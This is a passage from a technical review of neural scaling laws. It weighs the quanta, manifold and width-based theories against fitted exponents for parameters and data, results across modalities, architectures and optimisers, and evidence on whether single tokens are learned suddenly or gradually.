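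The original Chinchilla exponents are closer to the quanta formula than to equality, and Michaud and colleagues counted them as mild support for the formula. The corrected fit removes that support, because its α_D is less than one standard error from equality and, if the errors in the two exponents are independent, more than four standard errors above the quanta prediction. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla formula was designed for single-pass training with plentiful data, so its α_D may be an exponent in training steps rather than in dataset size.

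The two-layer transformers are a problem for every theory considered here. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted α_N separately at each amount of text, getting 0.29 to 0.46, and α_D separately at each model size, getting 0.48 to 0.55. No pairing of these values gives equality, let alone the quanta relation. The α_N values also fit poorly with Liu and Gore's theory, in which loss falls as 1/width. Only the width varied in these networks, and the parameter count included embeddings, which grow in proportion to width, so the theory should give an α_N between one-half and 1. Liu and Gore could reply that their law applies only to large, well-trained models.

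The formula is most accurate on the bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Barkeshli and colleagues generated this text from the frequencies of token pairs on the web. The task is essentially to learn a long table of probabilities, so it is closer to a list of independent items than ordinary language is. The measured α_D varied by about 0.05 between model sizes, which is roughly how far it was from the prediction.

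Michaud and colleagues also plotted exponents from a database of published scaling studies against their formula. Most of the points from an early study by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues lie below the line α_D = α_N, as the quanta theory requires. Points from the other studies scatter widely, and one study of recommendation systems has an α_D too high to fit on the plot. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the results were too messy to support or contradict their model. Even if all the points had lain below the line, they would not have favored skills over modes, because noisy data and single-pass training also make α_D smaller than α_N in the modes theory.

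Another test, which doesn't require estimating the irreducible loss, is how the best split of compute between parameters and tokens changes with scale. Under the quanta relation, the best model size grows with compute C as C^(1/(2+α_N)). With α_N = 0.34 this is C^0.43, so the best number of tokens per parameter should rise about fourfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute. If the parameter and data exponents are equal, that number should stay constant. Porian and colleagues measured C^0.50 after tuning hyperparameters for each model size, which favours equal exponents.

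For the two-layer transformers, the result of this test does not match the separate fits. Exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.51 for data imply that the best model size grows as C^0.59, faster than the best amount of data. Barkeshli and colleagues instead found that the best model size grows slightly more slowly than the best amount of data. Either one of the exponents is wrong, or the effects of size and data do not simply add.

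### Learning skills one after another

Michaud and several co-authors have since proposed a way for the quanta theory to produce equal exponents. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), they trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Rapid progress on it began when the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

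They explain it with sign descent, a simplified relative of the Adam optimiser that moves every parameter by a fixed amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. While the network is still learning the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned it, the gradient vanishes and the next skill gets the full step size. Every skill then takes about the same time, however rare it is. The number of skills learned is proportional to the number of steps S, and

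α_S = α = α_N.

Liu and colleagues checked the explanation in a toy model that represents each skill as a direction in parameter space. With plain gradient descent, the learning time of the rarer of two skills grew roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency, p. With sign descent, it levelled off at twice the learning time of the common skill, and Adam fell in between. In networks trained on 500 parity tasks, the best-performing Adam settings gave exponents between the original prediction, α/(1+α), and the Domino prediction, α. Michaud and colleagues had earlier measured learning times that also fall between the two predictions. At α = 0.4, learning times should grow as p^(−1) in the original theory and as p^(−0.71) in the Domino version, and they measured p^(−0.81). But their exponent in training steps, 0.45, was above both the original prediction of 0.29 and the Domino prediction of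 0.40.

This correction is plausible, since developers train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. With it, the theory could account for the corrected Chinchilla exponents. It does not explain an α_D of 0.51 alongside an α_N of 0.35, because even a perfect domino effect only makes the exponents equal. It also does not explain Kaplan's exponents, because Kaplan's data exponent comes from repeated passes over limited text, where the network can take more steps but cannot see more examples of a rare skill.

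The same shortage of examples must eventually stop the dominoes in single-pass training. The skill whose turn comes at step S has a frequency proportional to S^(−(1+α)). With a constant batch size, the network has by then seen a number of examples of that skill proportional to S·S^(−(1+α)), or S^(−α), so later skills have had fewer examples when their turn comes. If every skill needs a minimum number of examples, as the quanta theory assumes, the supply of examples must at some point limit learning, and the exponent falls back to α/(1+α).

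The theory would become untestable if its defenders could choose the learning dynamics after seeing the exponents. Allowing for inefficient use of parameters, as Zou and colleagues do, makes it even harder to test. With α_N = gα and α_D = α/(1+α), the two-layer exponents correspond to α = 1.04 and g = 0.34, but for any pair of exponents with α_D below 1, some α and g will fit.

The Domino version does make its own predictions. Switching from Adam to plain gradient descent should lower the exponent for training steps but leave the exponent for repeated data unchanged. Larger batches should postpone the shortage of examples. The optimiser should not affect α_N, but in the parity experiments one of the Adam settings gave a consistently lower α_N than the default, which is evidence against this prediction.

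Liu and colleagues' toy model suggests a larger departure from the quanta theory. If the frequency of a skill's use is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, both the original theory and its Domino version predict an α_N of zero. But when 1,000 skills had to share fewer than 1,000 dimensions, the toy model gave an α_N of about 0.34 for the same frequencies. Skills then overlap and interfere, so capacity no longer sets a simple limit on how many a network can learn. Liu and colleagues say only that this value "happens to be" the Chinchilla exponent.

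### How model size and data combine

The two exponents describe what happens when only one resource is scarce. A joint law must also describe the cases in between, and the simplest candidate is a strict bottleneck:

L − L∞ = max(A/N^α_N, B/D^α_D).

This follows from the quanta theory if the number of parameters and the amount of data each limit how many skills a network can learn, and the lower limit applies. Enlarging a network that is short of data would then not help it learn more skills.

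Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer tokens. According to the original Chinchilla formula, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 280 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.3, and one with 10 billion parameters needs about 38 billion. If the formula's parameter and data terms formed a strict bottleneck, with only the larger term adding to the loss, both models would need the same number of tokens, because data would be the limit for both.

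Videau and colleagues used the 404 Farseer runs, which range from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and from 1 billion to 512 billion tokens, to estimate how much the loss falls when a model of a given size gains a few parameters. This benefit grew roughly as D^0.13, where D is the number of tokens, or by a factor of about 2.2 over the whole range of data. Under a strict bottleneck, the benefit would be zero when data are scarce, while under an additive law like Chinchilla's it would not depend on the amount of data.

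The additive law is therefore much closer to the truth than the bottleneck, but its errors, which are small in the middle of the grid, grow towards the corners, where a model has far too much or too little data for its size. In Videau and colleagues' coupled law, L = L∞ + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k, the benefit of a larger model grows with data only if k is below 1. Kaplan's law has the same form, with k = α_D, b = 1 and a = α_N/α_D, but it ties the inner exponents to the outer one and leaves out L∞.

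The benefit of the extra exponent is clearest when the laws are fitted only to the runs that use the least compute. Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to small models trained on varying amounts of text and to models of varying size trained on little text, then predicted the losses of much larger models trained on much more text. On their own runs, the additive law had an average error of 14.6% and the coupled law 1.2%. On Farseer, the errors were 9.8% and 1.5%. The fitted runs show how the loss depends on each resource while the other is scarce, so predicting the large runs depends heavily on how the two effects combine.

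The extra constant alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the Farseer team's own law has more constants than the coupled law and predicted worse in every comparison. But when Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to the whole Farseer grid, the additive law was almost as accurate as the coupled law on the most distant runs, with an error of 2.5% compared with 2.3%.

Few theories predict how parameters and data interact. Lin and colleagues derive an additive loss only up to constant factors. Because the sum of two positive terms is never more than twice the larger one, their result is equally consistent with a strict bottleneck or a coupled law. Maloney and colleagues predict a specific form. When the hidden space is very large, their loss is (1/N + 1/D)^α, which is a coupled law with a = b = 1 and k = α.

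Liu and Gore expect the terms for size and data to add, with interactions that become negligible in large, well-trained models. The Farseer estimates suggest instead that the interaction stays about as important relative to the separate benefits of size and data. When N and D grow by the same factor, the benefits of a given percentage increase in size or data fall as that factor to the power −0.17 and −0.23, respectively, and the interaction falls with a power of −0.2. If the interaction were a product of Liu and Gore's two terms, the power would be −0.67. The estimates rely on second derivatives of measured losses, which are sensitive to noise, but the gap between −0.2 and −0.67 is large.

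The interaction also affects the comparison between α_N and α_D. With unlimited data, the coupled law gives α_N = ak. With a fixed, limited amount of data, the gap between a large enough model's loss and its limit shrinks as N^(−a), which is steeper when k is below 1. The same holds for data at a fixed model size. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted α_N at a fixed amount of data and α_D at a fixed model size, so both exponents may be too high.

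Runs at a constant number of tokens per parameter cannot establish how α_N relates to α_D. If D is always 20 times N and the exponents are equal, the size and data terms of an additive law shrink in exact proportion, and no fit can separate them. With Kaplan's exponents, the terms are nearly proportional. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* calculates that on such runs the constants of the Chinchilla law are far harder to determine than those of Kaplan's law. Comparing the exponents usefully therefore requires small models trained on far more text than usual and large models trained on far less. Developers seldom have a commercial reason to train such models.

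## Whether exponents change with data, modality and architecture

The theories differ most directly on whether the exponent changes with the training data. Liu and Gore's theory predicts that new data will change only the coefficients, while the theories based on manifolds, spectra, skills and correlations predict that the exponent will change with some statistic of the data. In their simplest versions, none of these theories predicts that a new architecture or optimiser will change the exponent, so changing either one tests them all.

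### Text, images and sound

Hestness, Narang and colleagues made an early comparison of exponents across fields in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). For each amount of training data, they searched for the best model size and recorded its error. The error fell with an exponent of 0.066 for predicting the next word, 0.094 for predicting the next character, 0.13 for translating German into English, 0.30 for recognising speech and 0.35 for classifying ImageNet photographs. They concluded that the exponent probably depends on the problem or its data.

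Much of this fivefold range could come from the irreducible loss, which these fits leave out, so the range may be weaker evidence for the data-based theories than it seems. The irreducible loss is close to zero for ImageNet, because a photograph nearly determines its class, and large for text, because many different words could come next. If the true exponent were one-third everywhere, the fitted values would be about 0.33 for ImageNet and below 0.1 for text, which is roughly the pattern in the data. The exponent also depends on the measure of error: for the same ImageNet networks, it was 0.31 for how often the top guess was wrong and 0.49 for how often all of the top five guesses were wrong.

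Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained similar transformers to predict images, video and computer-generated maths problems one token at a time. They fitted an irreducible loss for every kind of data except text.

| Data | α_N | Exponent of the best model size in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16 by 16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.75 |
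| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Maths problems | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Text (whole loss) | 0.07 | 0.73 |

The image rows are the most informative because they show the same web photographs shrunk to different sizes. For images, video and maths, Henighan and colleagues kept the width at about ten times the depth, so Liu and Gore's formula would give an α_N of one-third. None of the measured values is close. An error in the irreducible loss is unlikely to explain the gap, at least for the highest-resolution images. To get an exponent of one-third between 1 million and 100 million parameters, the irreducible loss would have to be about 0.12 nats above the fitted 2.20, but a separate fit of the loss against compute gave 2.21.

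The manifold theory correctly predicts that α_N falls as images get finer. Finer images contain more independent detail, and the implied dimension, 4/α_N, rises from 17 to 31. But the input also grows from 192 to 3,072 tokens, and its length alone might limit the smaller networks' performance. The result also may not count against Liu and Gore, who make their claim for current language models, not models of pixels.

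The exponents in the last column vary much less, and Henighan and colleagues call them nearly universal. But they depend only on the ratio of the exponents for model size and training, so they can agree while both of those exponents change. Tuning lowered Porian and colleagues' value for text to 0.50, so shared training choices may also explain the agreement.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), which studies models that learn several kinds of data at once, reports that the best amount of data grows with compute C as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision. Under an additive loss law, α_N is then about 1.1 times α_D for language and 1.7 times for vision. Equal α_N and α_D would give C^0.5 for both.

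*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports a conflicting result for vision. In its 268 runs, text and vision both did best when parameters and data grew in balance, but for audio, extra compute was better used on parameters than on data. The conflict may come from how the images were encoded or how error was measured. Khandelwal and colleagues turn images into discrete tokens and include the accompanying text in the vision loss.

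### Board games

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, learns by playing against itself, using a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players of many sizes on Connect Four, which allows at most 7 moves per turn, and Pentago, which allows up to 288. They measured playing strength γ, defined so that player i has an expected score of γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j) against player j. Strength grew with the number of parameters N as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago, and with compute C as C^0.55 in both games. A player with twice the parameters of its opponent would score about 65%.

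Matching exponents in such different games suggest universality, but a data-based theory could also predict them. A follow-up paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), found that the frequencies of board positions followed power laws with similar slopes in both games, between about 0.8 and 1.0. Random moves produced nearly the same pattern, so it seems to come from the branching of the game tree. The scaling exponents are not the same in every game. Data from Andy Jones's study of Hex imply a compute exponent of about 1.3, although Jones increased depth along with width.

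Neumann and Gros then changed the position frequencies without retraining the networks. They did this by varying AlphaZero's temperature, which controls how often it plays moves other than the one its search rates highest. At low temperatures, a few games recur and the rest of the frequency curve becomes steeper. The exponent of strength in N changed with that slope, but not in proportion. Worse play cannot explain this, because move quality declined only at temperatures above 0.5, while the slope changed only below that. The size exponent of a fixed set of networks can therefore depend on the positions used to test them.

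The result does not transfer easily to language models because it concerns playing strength rather than loss. The networks' loss on positions labelled by a perfect solver predicted their strength poorly. At the lowest temperatures, the often-repeated games also make up 75% to 90% of all positions, so the slope of the remainder is hard to interpret.

### Changing the data on purpose

Comparing modalities means changing the length of the input, its encoding and often the measure of error all at once. Bahri and colleagues changed one property at a time. Merging CIFAR-100 classes left α_D unchanged, whereas adding noise to CIFAR-10 images or switching to another dataset had a strong effect on it, as the manifold theory predicts.

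However, noise also makes some pictures impossible to classify, which raises the irreducible loss and flattens the curve of total loss. The networks also made many passes over their images, so the results concern a shortage of examples, while Liu and Gore's α_D concerns a shortage of training steps. The same mismatch applies to the TinyStories and WikiText exponents.

Choosing the training examples carefully might change the scaling even more. Cagnetta and colleagues credit Ben Sorscher and co-authors with showing in 2022, in theory and in practice, that data curation can make the error fall faster than a power law. Hutter's memorising learner illustrates why curation could matter. On randomly drawn examples, its error falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), because common items recur. If a curator removed the repeats and kept the D most common items, the error would fall as D^(−α), which raises the exponent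 from 0.25 to 0.34 when α = 0.34. However, D counts only the examples kept, and the curator needs a much larger pool to choose from.

Mixing different sources, by contrast, seems to affect mainly the coefficients. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that the exponents for dividing compute between parameters and text stay in a similar range across mixtures. Khandelwal and colleagues build this into their formula. Each kind of data has its own exponents, and the rest of the mixture changes only the effective number of parameters,

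N_eff = N·e^(c(1−h)),

where h is that kind's share of the tokens and c is a fitted constant. For a given mixture this multiplies N by a constant, which changes A and leaves the exponent alone. The data term has similar factors for repetition and for interference from other kinds of data.

In three runs outside the fitted range, including a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, the formula predicted eight of nine losses to within 2.6%. The exception was the text loss of a model trained first on text alone and then on a mixture that was four-fifths images and sound.

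This success does not favour fixed exponents over the data-based theories. In the quanta theory, halving the share of text halves how often each text skill is used but leaves the slope of the frequency distribution unchanged. Under both views, then, changing the mix of unrelated sources should affect only the coefficients. Telling the two apart requires changing the structure of the text itself.

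### Random walks without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues removed power laws from the data. They connected 8,192 nodes at random with about 53,000 edges, or about 13 neighbours per node. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next node in a walk that moved to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step. All nodes were about equally common, and so were all transitions. Correlations faded exponentially with distance, and the spectrum of the graph had no power-law tail. The data also had no obvious manifold, because the nodes were arbitrary labels.

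The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 in parameters and 0.75 in data. Exponential fits had about 7 times as much squared error for parameters and about 24 times as much for data.

The power law in data is not very surprising, because a program that only counted transitions would have an excess loss of about 49,000/D nats. This is an instance of the variance-limited scaling that Bahri and colleagues described. The power law in parameters is harder for the data-based theories to explain, because learning equally common transitions one at a time would make the loss fall linearly with the number of parameters.

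Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger networks find good solutions more easily during training. They also suggest that power laws may develop in a network's internal activations even when the data have none, but they did not measure this. If so, a spectral theory could still describe the loss, but the spectrum would not come from the data.

### From web text to pairs of tokens

Barkeshli and colleagues also simplified real text. They trained one- and two-layer transformers on web text, then trained new models on the output of each. The simplest version was bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it. As the text becomes simpler, context helps less with prediction, and the estimated irreducible loss rises from 3.2 nats for web text to 5.4 for bigram text.

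The table gives average exponents for the graphs and the texts. The last column is a new calculation from the published settings, not a result of Barkeshli and colleagues.

| Training data | α_N | α_D | Exponent in width (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 | 3.2 |
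| Graph with power-law connections, 8,192 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.6 |

Under these matched settings, nearly all of the change in α_N occurs between bigram text and the output of a one-layer transformer, although Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady change as text becomes more complex. The α_N values for the other three texts differ by less than the variation within each experiment. α_D stays near 0.5 for all the texts, rising slightly as the text gets simpler.

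So a power-law loss does not require a power law in the data, and Liu and Gore cite the graph experiments in support of that view. But the same experiments are evidence against fixed exponents. With the same network and training settings, α_N nearly doubles between web text and bigram text, and it varies even more between graphs. This variation also doesn't match what the data-based theories predict. Giving a graph power-law connections made no clear difference to α_N, but changing the graph's size and density changed it a lot.

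The values for the largest graph are the least certain, because fitting a power law in N instead of an exponential reduced the squared error only to a third. All the graph results also depended on a careful search for training settings.

### The same results in terms of width

Because the depth stayed the same in these experiments, the fair test of Liu and Gore's theory is its exponent of 1 in width. A two-layer transformer with width m and a vocabulary of V tokens has about

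N = V·m + 24m²

parameters if, as here, the input and output share one embedding table. For web text V is 50,257. As the width rises from 128 to 4,096, a factor of 32, N rises from 6.8 million to 609 million, a factor of 89. The exponent in width is therefore

0.50 × log 89 / log 32 ≈ 0.65.

This assumes that every experiment used two layers and the full range of widths. For any other range of widths, the conversion factor would still be between 1 and 2, since N grows at least as fast as m and at most as fast as m². The exponent in width must therefore be between 0.5 and 1 for web text and at least 2.4 for the largest graph.

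The calculated values fall on both sides of 1, so the variation in α_N does not come only from counting embeddings. Some of the graph results may lie outside the theory's range, because interference between features causes a 1/width loss only if the features far outnumber the dimensions, and the widest network had four times as many dimensions as the smallest graph had nodes. That explanation does not work for text, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Liu and Gore would have to argue instead that their law applies only to large, well-trained models. The training setup does matter, since the α_N of 0.35 measured with the standard parameterization converts to a width exponent of only about 0.4.

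### Changing the network or the optimiser

Hestness and colleagues also compared architectures on the same data, and nothing they tried on a given task clearly changed the exponent. Leaving out the irreducible loss does less harm in these comparisons because all the networks share it. Three recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, differed in depth and design but had exponents within about 1% of 0.0656. In character prediction, replacing plain gradient descent with Adam lowered the loss by about 5% but moved the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. Two speech recognisers with very different designs shared an exponent of 0.30.

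Later examples fit the same pattern. Liu and Gore cite a comparison in which the newer optimiser Muon was faster than Adam by a constant factor and had a similar exponent. They expect the same of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, and of looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites work by Volkova and colleagues, who extrapolated more reliably when they gave all optimisers the same exponents and let only the effective resources differ. This supports sharing exponents in a forecast, but it doesn't establish that the exponents are equal, because a formula with fewer free constants often extrapolates better even when it is slightly wrong.

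Several exceptions involve an architecture that matches the structure of the data. Wang points to models of the forces between atoms, where building the problem's symmetry into the network changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. The manifold theory can explain this, because a network that automatically treats a rotated molecule as the same molecule doesn't have to learn along the three directions of rotation, which lowers the effective dimension. Similarly, convolutional networks had twice the exponent of transformers on the artificial grammars that Cagnetta, Favero and others studied.

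Other exceptions are harder to interpret. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) cites a particle physics experiment in which six classifiers had data exponents from 0.037 to 0.105 on the same task. A looped mixture-of-experts model in Wang's survey improved faster with compute than an unlooped one, but the two also differed in width, number of experts and attention. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, switching to a mixture of experts raised the exponent with which the optimal amount of language data grows with compute from 0.53 to 0.59. This means the ratio of α_N to α_D changed, because changing the coefficients alone would not affect that exponent.

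An apparent effect of architecture on the exponent may also disappear at larger scale if the networks tested were too small. Bahri and colleagues found that α_D increased with width up to a critical width, and *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) reports that it rises with model size and levels off in deeper networks.

Wang offers a simple model of how the data and the network could together set the exponent. Suppose the j-th most important item has an importance of j^(−1.6). A network that learns the items strictly in order has an exponent of 0.6. Another network, with room for N items, has learned the first N^0.25 items but missed the next one. If it has learned nothing useful beyond that item, the exponent is 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15. If it has otherwise learned the most important items, the missed item dominates the loss, and the exponent is 0.25 × 1.6, or 0.4. The data are the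 same in all three cases, so the exponents differ because of the order of learning.

To test for such a joint effect, Wang proposes training two systems on two tasks and measuring beforehand how each system learns the structure of each task. If data alone set the exponent, the two systems should have equal exponents on each task. If the exponent is fixed, all four exponents should be equal. If each system improves faster than the other on a different task, as the earlier measurements predicted, neither the data nor the network alone can explain the exponents.

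## The shape of loss curves for single tokens

Sudden and gradual learning can give exactly the same average loss. For example, four models, each eight times larger than the last, might be tested on 16 tokens. If learning is sudden, each token has a reducible loss of 1.6 nats until a model learns it and zero afterwards. If learning is gradual, the loss on every token halves from each model to the next.

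| Relative model size | Sudden case: tokens not yet learned | Sudden case: mean loss | Gradual case: loss on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 512 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The exponent is one-third in both cases. But in the sudden case, the third model has a loss of zero on 12 tokens and 1.6 on the other four, while in the gradual case it has a loss of 0.4 on all 16.

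Loss curves for real tokens are harder to interpret, partly because the loss on a token can rise when a model improves. For example, if a small model gives a surprising word a probability of 20% and a larger, more accurate model gives it 5%, the loss on that word rises from 1.6 to 3.0 nats, even though the larger model does better on average over all the words that could have appeared there.

### What the theories expect of one token

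If a network approximates a smooth function, a typical token should improve a little with each increase in size. Sharma and Kaplan's cell argument also implies that, where several words are plausible, the loss on one token should approach its limit, from above or below, with about half the exponent of the average loss. The loss on the word that actually came depends directly on the error in its probability, which can be positive or negative and shrinks as N^(−2/d). Averaging over the possible words cancels these effects and leaves only the squared errors, which shrink as N^(−4/d).

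In the quanta theory, the loss on a token that needs one skill stays flat, drops, and then stays flat again. Nam and colleagues' formula gives the length of the drop. For a skill whose strength starts at 0.001, training time only doubles between 10% and 90% learned.

Under Liu and Gore's theory, too, tokens can improve at different times. In the softmax calculation, a token with a close rival improves only once the model has moved their logits far enough apart. For two candidates separated by a scaled gap Δ, the loss is log(1 + e^(−σΔ)), where σ grows as τ^(1/3). The loss therefore falls from 90% to 10% of its initial value over a roughly 6,000-fold increase in training, compared with a doubling for a discrete skill. This makes the width of the decline a better test between the two theories than its timing.

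Cagnetta and colleagues' theory concerns the amount of training text. If a token's only useful clue is 40 tokens back, its loss should stay flat until the prediction horizon reaches 40 tokens, and then fall. Someone who knows where the clue is could predict roughly when the loss will start to fall.

### One-gene and many-gene tokens in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of test text. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size and changed little at the others. They call these tokens monogenic, since a single quantum would explain the drop. Most tokens were polygenic, meaning their loss fell at several sizes.

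Unlike in the parity task, the losses on single tokens did not form two peaks. Values near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats. The absence of two peaks is only weak evidence against discrete skills. The losses before and after learning differ from token to token, so the peaks would blur together even if each token's loss could take only two values.

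The polygenic reading can fit any declining curve exactly with only a few quanta. For seven model sizes, six quanta are enough, one for each gap between consecutive sizes. Even a rising curve would not refute the theory, because a quantum only has to lower the average loss on the tokens that use it. The derivation of α_N also still holds if the benefits of different quanta add up, because the mean loss is then still a sum over quanta. Calling most tokens polygenic therefore removes only the theory's most distinctive prediction.

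Some sharp drops may be noise, because each Pythia size in this study is a single training run, and two runs of the same size would not give a token exactly the same loss. Suppose the loss on a typical token varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Among 10 million tokens, about 2,000 would then appear to drop by more than 2.5 nats between two neighbouring sizes by chance. A search for the sharpest curves would find these tokens. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that noise might explain the transitions and suggest training several runs at each size.

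Some predictions get worse for a while even as average loss falls. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model has to prefer "Mary" to "John". Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, its accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while its mean loss on a sample of ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80 nats. The model seems to learn to copy names before it learns to suppress the repeated one. Learning independent skills that never hurt performance would not produce this dip.

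### The same token in other training runs

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differ in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. For each of four tasks, the researchers took a single prompt and looked for the checkpoint at which the correct next token became the most likely one.

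On a task that required repeating a string, all ten runs learned the answer at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. Runs learned to complete the sentence about Mary and John less reliably, and models about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) often lacked this ability at the end of training. Some jumps therefore recur in every run while others depend on the seed, so a curve that uses one run per size can show a jump, no jump or a reversal on the same token.

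There is also evidence that the jumps have a definite cause. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. In the repetition task, two of the heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to patterns for finding the previous token and copying.

However, the model improved suddenly at different times on different prompts for the same copying task. If copying were one quantum, all the tokens that need it should improve together. The heads responsible for different prompts overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance, but still only 23% on average. The researchers speculate that a model learns separately how to copy and when to copy. Each prompt would then depend on at least two abilities, and the number of quanta would again depend on how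 finely one divides the task.

### Whether the metric creates the jump

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many sudden improvements in language models are artefacts of how researchers score them. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all five of its digits are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%, and one that gets each right 90% of the time scores 59%. Steady progress on single digits then looks like a sudden jump in ability.

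Per-token loss avoids this problem, but a steady fall in loss can still look like a sudden jump when plotted as probability. If the loss on a token falls in equal steps from 7 nats to 1, the token's probability stays below 2% for the first half of the decline and then climbs to 37%. Baherwani and colleagues plot the probability of the correct token, so their curves alone do not rule out a steadier decline in the loss, although the transplanted attention patterns show that something specific changed.

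*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) contains the strongest reply to the artefact argument. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, changing only the seed between runs of the same size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when they replaced the all-or-nothing score with the highest loss on any one digit, which changes continuously.

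They found the same split on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a model with half a billion parameters, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and 10% MMLU questions. Some runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The losses on the answers also formed two groups, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The training losses of the same models had one smooth peak.

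These experiments tested whole tasks, most of them unlike the training data, and a reset model may behave differently from one trained from scratch. But they are direct evidence that runs can still split into successes and failures on a continuous measure.

Michaud and colleagues suggested checking whether a token's mean loss across seeds falls smoothly as models grow, but the mean can fall smoothly even if each run either learns the token or doesn't. Suppose a token's loss is 4 nats in runs that have not learned it and 0.5 in runs that have, and the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 50% to 90% with model size. The mean loss then falls from 3.65 to 2.25 to 0.85 nats. Zhao and colleagues observed this pattern in scores. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the mean score and the share of successful runs rose gradually.

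Learning can be gradual even when the loss really does jump. Boaz Barak and co-authors showed in 2022 that a network learning a single parity makes steady progress in its weights long before its loss changes. Similarly, in Nam and colleagues' formula, a skill's strength grows tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, in the first half of the time it takes the skill to become 10% learned, yet this hardly affects the loss. "Learned or not learned" may therefore describe a network's predictions well but misdescribe the learning process inside it.

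### Token losses at larger scale

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for sudden learning in more than 110 training runs on real text. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with two flat stretches and a drop between them, to the loss on each token. They defined the token's learning time as the centre of the drop. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the learning times roughly followed a power law, with most tokens learned early and a long tail learned late.

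The drops in loss had similar shapes whenever they occurred. Placing a copy of one average drop at every token's learning time closely reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve. The method also worked when the researchers varied the amount of data (50 runs) and the size of the model (60 runs). They conclude that the power law comes mainly from when tokens are learned, and that the shape of the individual drops matters little.

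In a control experiment, the training data were arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. Losses on individual answers still dropped sharply, but the mean loss fell almost linearly. This supports the idea that the distribution of difficulty shapes the average curve.

The evidence for steps in natural text is less conclusive than the title of the work implies. If the fitted curves match the individual tokens, the average of those curves must match the overall loss, whatever the true shape of the declines. The learning times come from the same loss curves they are used to reproduce, so the match does not predict an exponent. A sigmoid can also be shallow enough to fit a gradual decline. Wang and colleagues use representative examples to argue that single tokens do not follow power-law curves, and they chose the 50 further curves in their appendix for their strong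 signal. They do fit a power law for whole passages.

One group compared three runs with different seeds and found that loss on the example tokens dropped at similar times in all three. Baherwani and colleagues found much more variation. Model size may explain the difference, since Baherwani and colleagues' largest model had 410 million parameters and larger models were more consistent. But both groups illustrated their point with selected tokens or tasks, and the three-run comparison only shows how loss changes over training steps. Across model sizes, the largest model used only about 12 times as much computation per token as the smallest, which is a short range for distinguishing a sudden drop from a gradual one.

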